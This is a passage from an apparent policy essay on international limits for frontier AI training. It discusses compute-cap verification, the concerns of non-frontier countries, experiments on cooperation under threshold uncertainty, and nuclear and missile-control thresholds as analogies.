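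The cap would also become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research too, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find a few people doing restricted research.

A formal treaty is unlikely in the near future, as China-US Focus argues, and parallel promises by China and the United States would still be hard to verify and enforce. For now, studying verification together is more useful than making it a condition for all cooperation. Engineers from both countries could test verification methods on a small data centre before anyone relied on those methods to enforce a limit.

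### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries will never train a frontier model, so under a strict limit they would give up little and gain some protection from models built elsewhere, though they also have reasons to be suspicious of such a limit.

A cap on training would let the leading countries keep their powerful models while preventing others from catching up. Some governments resent the precedent set by nuclear treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers, and India has refused to sign it, calling it discriminatory. Governments can also cut off access to AI for strategic reasons, as American chip restrictions show.

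Countries may also fear being left out of decisions about limits. The United States and China could negotiate a limit and bring it into force before other governments saw the draft. China has tried to appeal to such countries, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Some governments may join such a partnership for the technology, whatever they think of China's views on safety.

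One remedy is to offer countries something in return for accepting limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Richer countries later set up a fund to help pay for substitutes. An AI agreement could offer computing power, training for local experts and access to models.

The comparison is imperfect, because a safer refrigerant does not give its user the power to harm others. If an agreement gave every member a copy of a highly capable model, it would spread the dangers it was meant to limit. Access through a developer's servers would be safer, but the developer or its government could withdraw it, as many countries fear. The best offers are probably those that are useful without a frontier model, such as money for cyber defences and laboratories that can test models in local languages.

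#### Does frontier risk crowd out present harms?

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and rights groups, objected to the Bletchley summit's emphasis in an open letter to Sunak in October 2023. They said the summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI, who could lose their jobs or face unfair algorithmic decisions about credit or benefits. In a government with few AI specialists, negotiating a threshold for biological weapons takes officials away from work such as investigating a biased welfare system.

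Some evidence suggests that warnings of catastrophe do not distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. They report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that reading about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

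The experiments are a good answer to the claim about public attention, but they did not measure government spending or what ministers discuss at summits, where one subject can displace another. The stronger reply is that some measures help with both problems. Reports of serious incidents and access for independent testers can reveal discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, if the rules cover both. A compute cap does not help someone wrongly refused a benefit, so its supporters should not present it as a solution to both problems.

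### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger begins

Even governments with similar interests could fail to cooperate because they do not know when a model becomes too dangerous. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They recruited 400 people, divided them into groups of ten and gave each player money to buy up to 20 counters for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each counter paid every player in the group €0.05. If a group bought too few counters to avert a catastrophe, each member lost €15.

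In one version, the players knew that they needed 150 counters, or 15 each. They could discuss a target and make non-binding pledges. In another version, they knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

The change reverses a player's incentive to buy more counters. If the group needs 150 and the nine other players have bought 15 each, the last player's final five counters cost €5 and save that player €15, so buying them is in the player's own interest. If the number needed is unknown, each extra counter above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gains €0.20 from a counter that costs €1. The whole group gains €2, so everyone would be better off if all the players bought more, but each player is better off leaving it to the others.

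People behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Most groups avoided the catastrophe when they knew how many counters they needed, but when they didn't know, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe was almost certain. In another version, the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20, but this made little difference. Barrett and Dannenberg thought these results could explain why countries agree on the goal of avoiding dangerous climate change but act as if they were unaware of the risk.

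A second paper, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), reports an experiment that varied how uncertain the danger point was. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range of possible danger points was narrow and almost never when it was wide. With the payoffs above, groups should begin to cooperate when the range narrows to about 16 counters, because only then is an expensive counter worth its price to the player who buys it. Better science may therefore do little for cooperation until it narrows the range enough, and then help a great deal.

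At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe but did not say which capabilities would be too dangerous. Each could therefore hope that the next model would still be safe and that others would hold back first. The experiments are a useful but limited comparison for AI, and they suggest that research on where the danger begins would help more than research on how bad a catastrophe would be.

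The game differs from frontier AI in three important ways. First, the players were equal, whereas a few governments control most frontier development and could do much of the work by themselves. Second, a player who bought too few counters saved money, while a government that refuses to hold back may also gain a military or economic advantage over its rivals, so the temptation is greater. Third, AI may have no single danger point. The risk of a cyberattack probably rises gradually as models improve, with separate dangers appearing at different times.

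Even if there is no exact point at which AI becomes dangerous, governments can still choose a number and treat it as the limit, as they have with nuclear material and missiles. Each government could then judge its own conduct and the others' by the same clear standard. This would work only if governments believed the number reflected the real danger well enough to be worth respecting, and if they could tell who had exceeded it.

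### Two numbers that governments agreed on

#### The IAEA's "significant quantity"

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors must be able to detect in good time if a country diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use. Governments agreed on this phrase in the early 1970s without giving a number. Expert advisers to the agency supplied one later in the decade. They defined a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which nobody can exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The main values are:

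- 8 kilograms of plutonium;
- 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

A significant quantity includes the material that an inexperienced country would probably lose while making its first weapon. Inspectors use these quantities to plan their work. For example, they aim to detect a missing significant quantity of plutonium within about a month if a country could use it directly in a weapon. Countries are also forbidden to divert smaller amounts, so the quantity determines how hard inspectors look and is not a legal limit.

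Critics have long said that the figures are too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the agency should cut the figures to about an eighth, or 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 of highly enriched uranium. The agency has kept its main figures. Lower ones would require more inspections and more precise measurements than some plants can manage. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities even at the current figure.

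The agency's worst failure was missing a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which inspectors discovered after the Gulf War of 1991. The number had little to do with this failure, because Iraq had run the programme partly at sites it had never declared. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors enforcing an AI limit would face the same problem if they could check only the data centres that a country declared.

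#### The missile limits of 1987

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among countries that export missile technology. The G7 countries set it up in 1987 to make it harder for others to acquire missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

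The founding members of the Missile Technology Control Regime chose 500 kilograms as the likely weight of a fairly simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as the distance that would matter in the smallest regions where a country might use one. Both numbers were rough, but engineers could check a missile against them. In the early 1990s the members extended their controls to systems that could carry chemical or biological weapons, which can be much lighter. They kept the original limits for the strictest controls and added looser controls for systems with the same range but a smaller payload.

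Manufacturers can design missiles to fall just below the limit. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just below both figures. AI developers could likewise train models just below a compute threshold. Buyers can also trade payload for range, because a missile with a lighter load flies further. Members therefore have to judge what a missile could do, and not only what its seller advertises. Similarly, a small AI model can become much more capable with further training or more computing time.

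Critics also complain that the regime has no inspectors or penalties, and that countries outside it, such as North Korea and Iran, have built or sold long-range missiles. China is not a member, although it promised in the 1990s to follow the original guidelines. The regime has probably made missile programmes slower and more expensive without stopping the most determined ones.

Drones have caused the most trouble for the Missile Technology Control Regime. Its members were thinking mainly of missiles when they set the limit in 1987, but large surveillance drones can also exceed it. Members change the rules only by consensus, and the United States tried to have them relaxed for drones but could not get every member to agree. In July 2020, it announced that it would apply the less restrictive rules to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, and the other members had no way to prevent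 this.

The missile limits were in place for more than three decades before a change in technology put that much strain on them, and eight kilograms of plutonium are about as dangerous now as in the 1970s. By contrast, a limit on training compute could become outdated within two or three years, so governments would need to agree at the start on how often to revise it, who would propose the new figure and what would apply if they could not agree.
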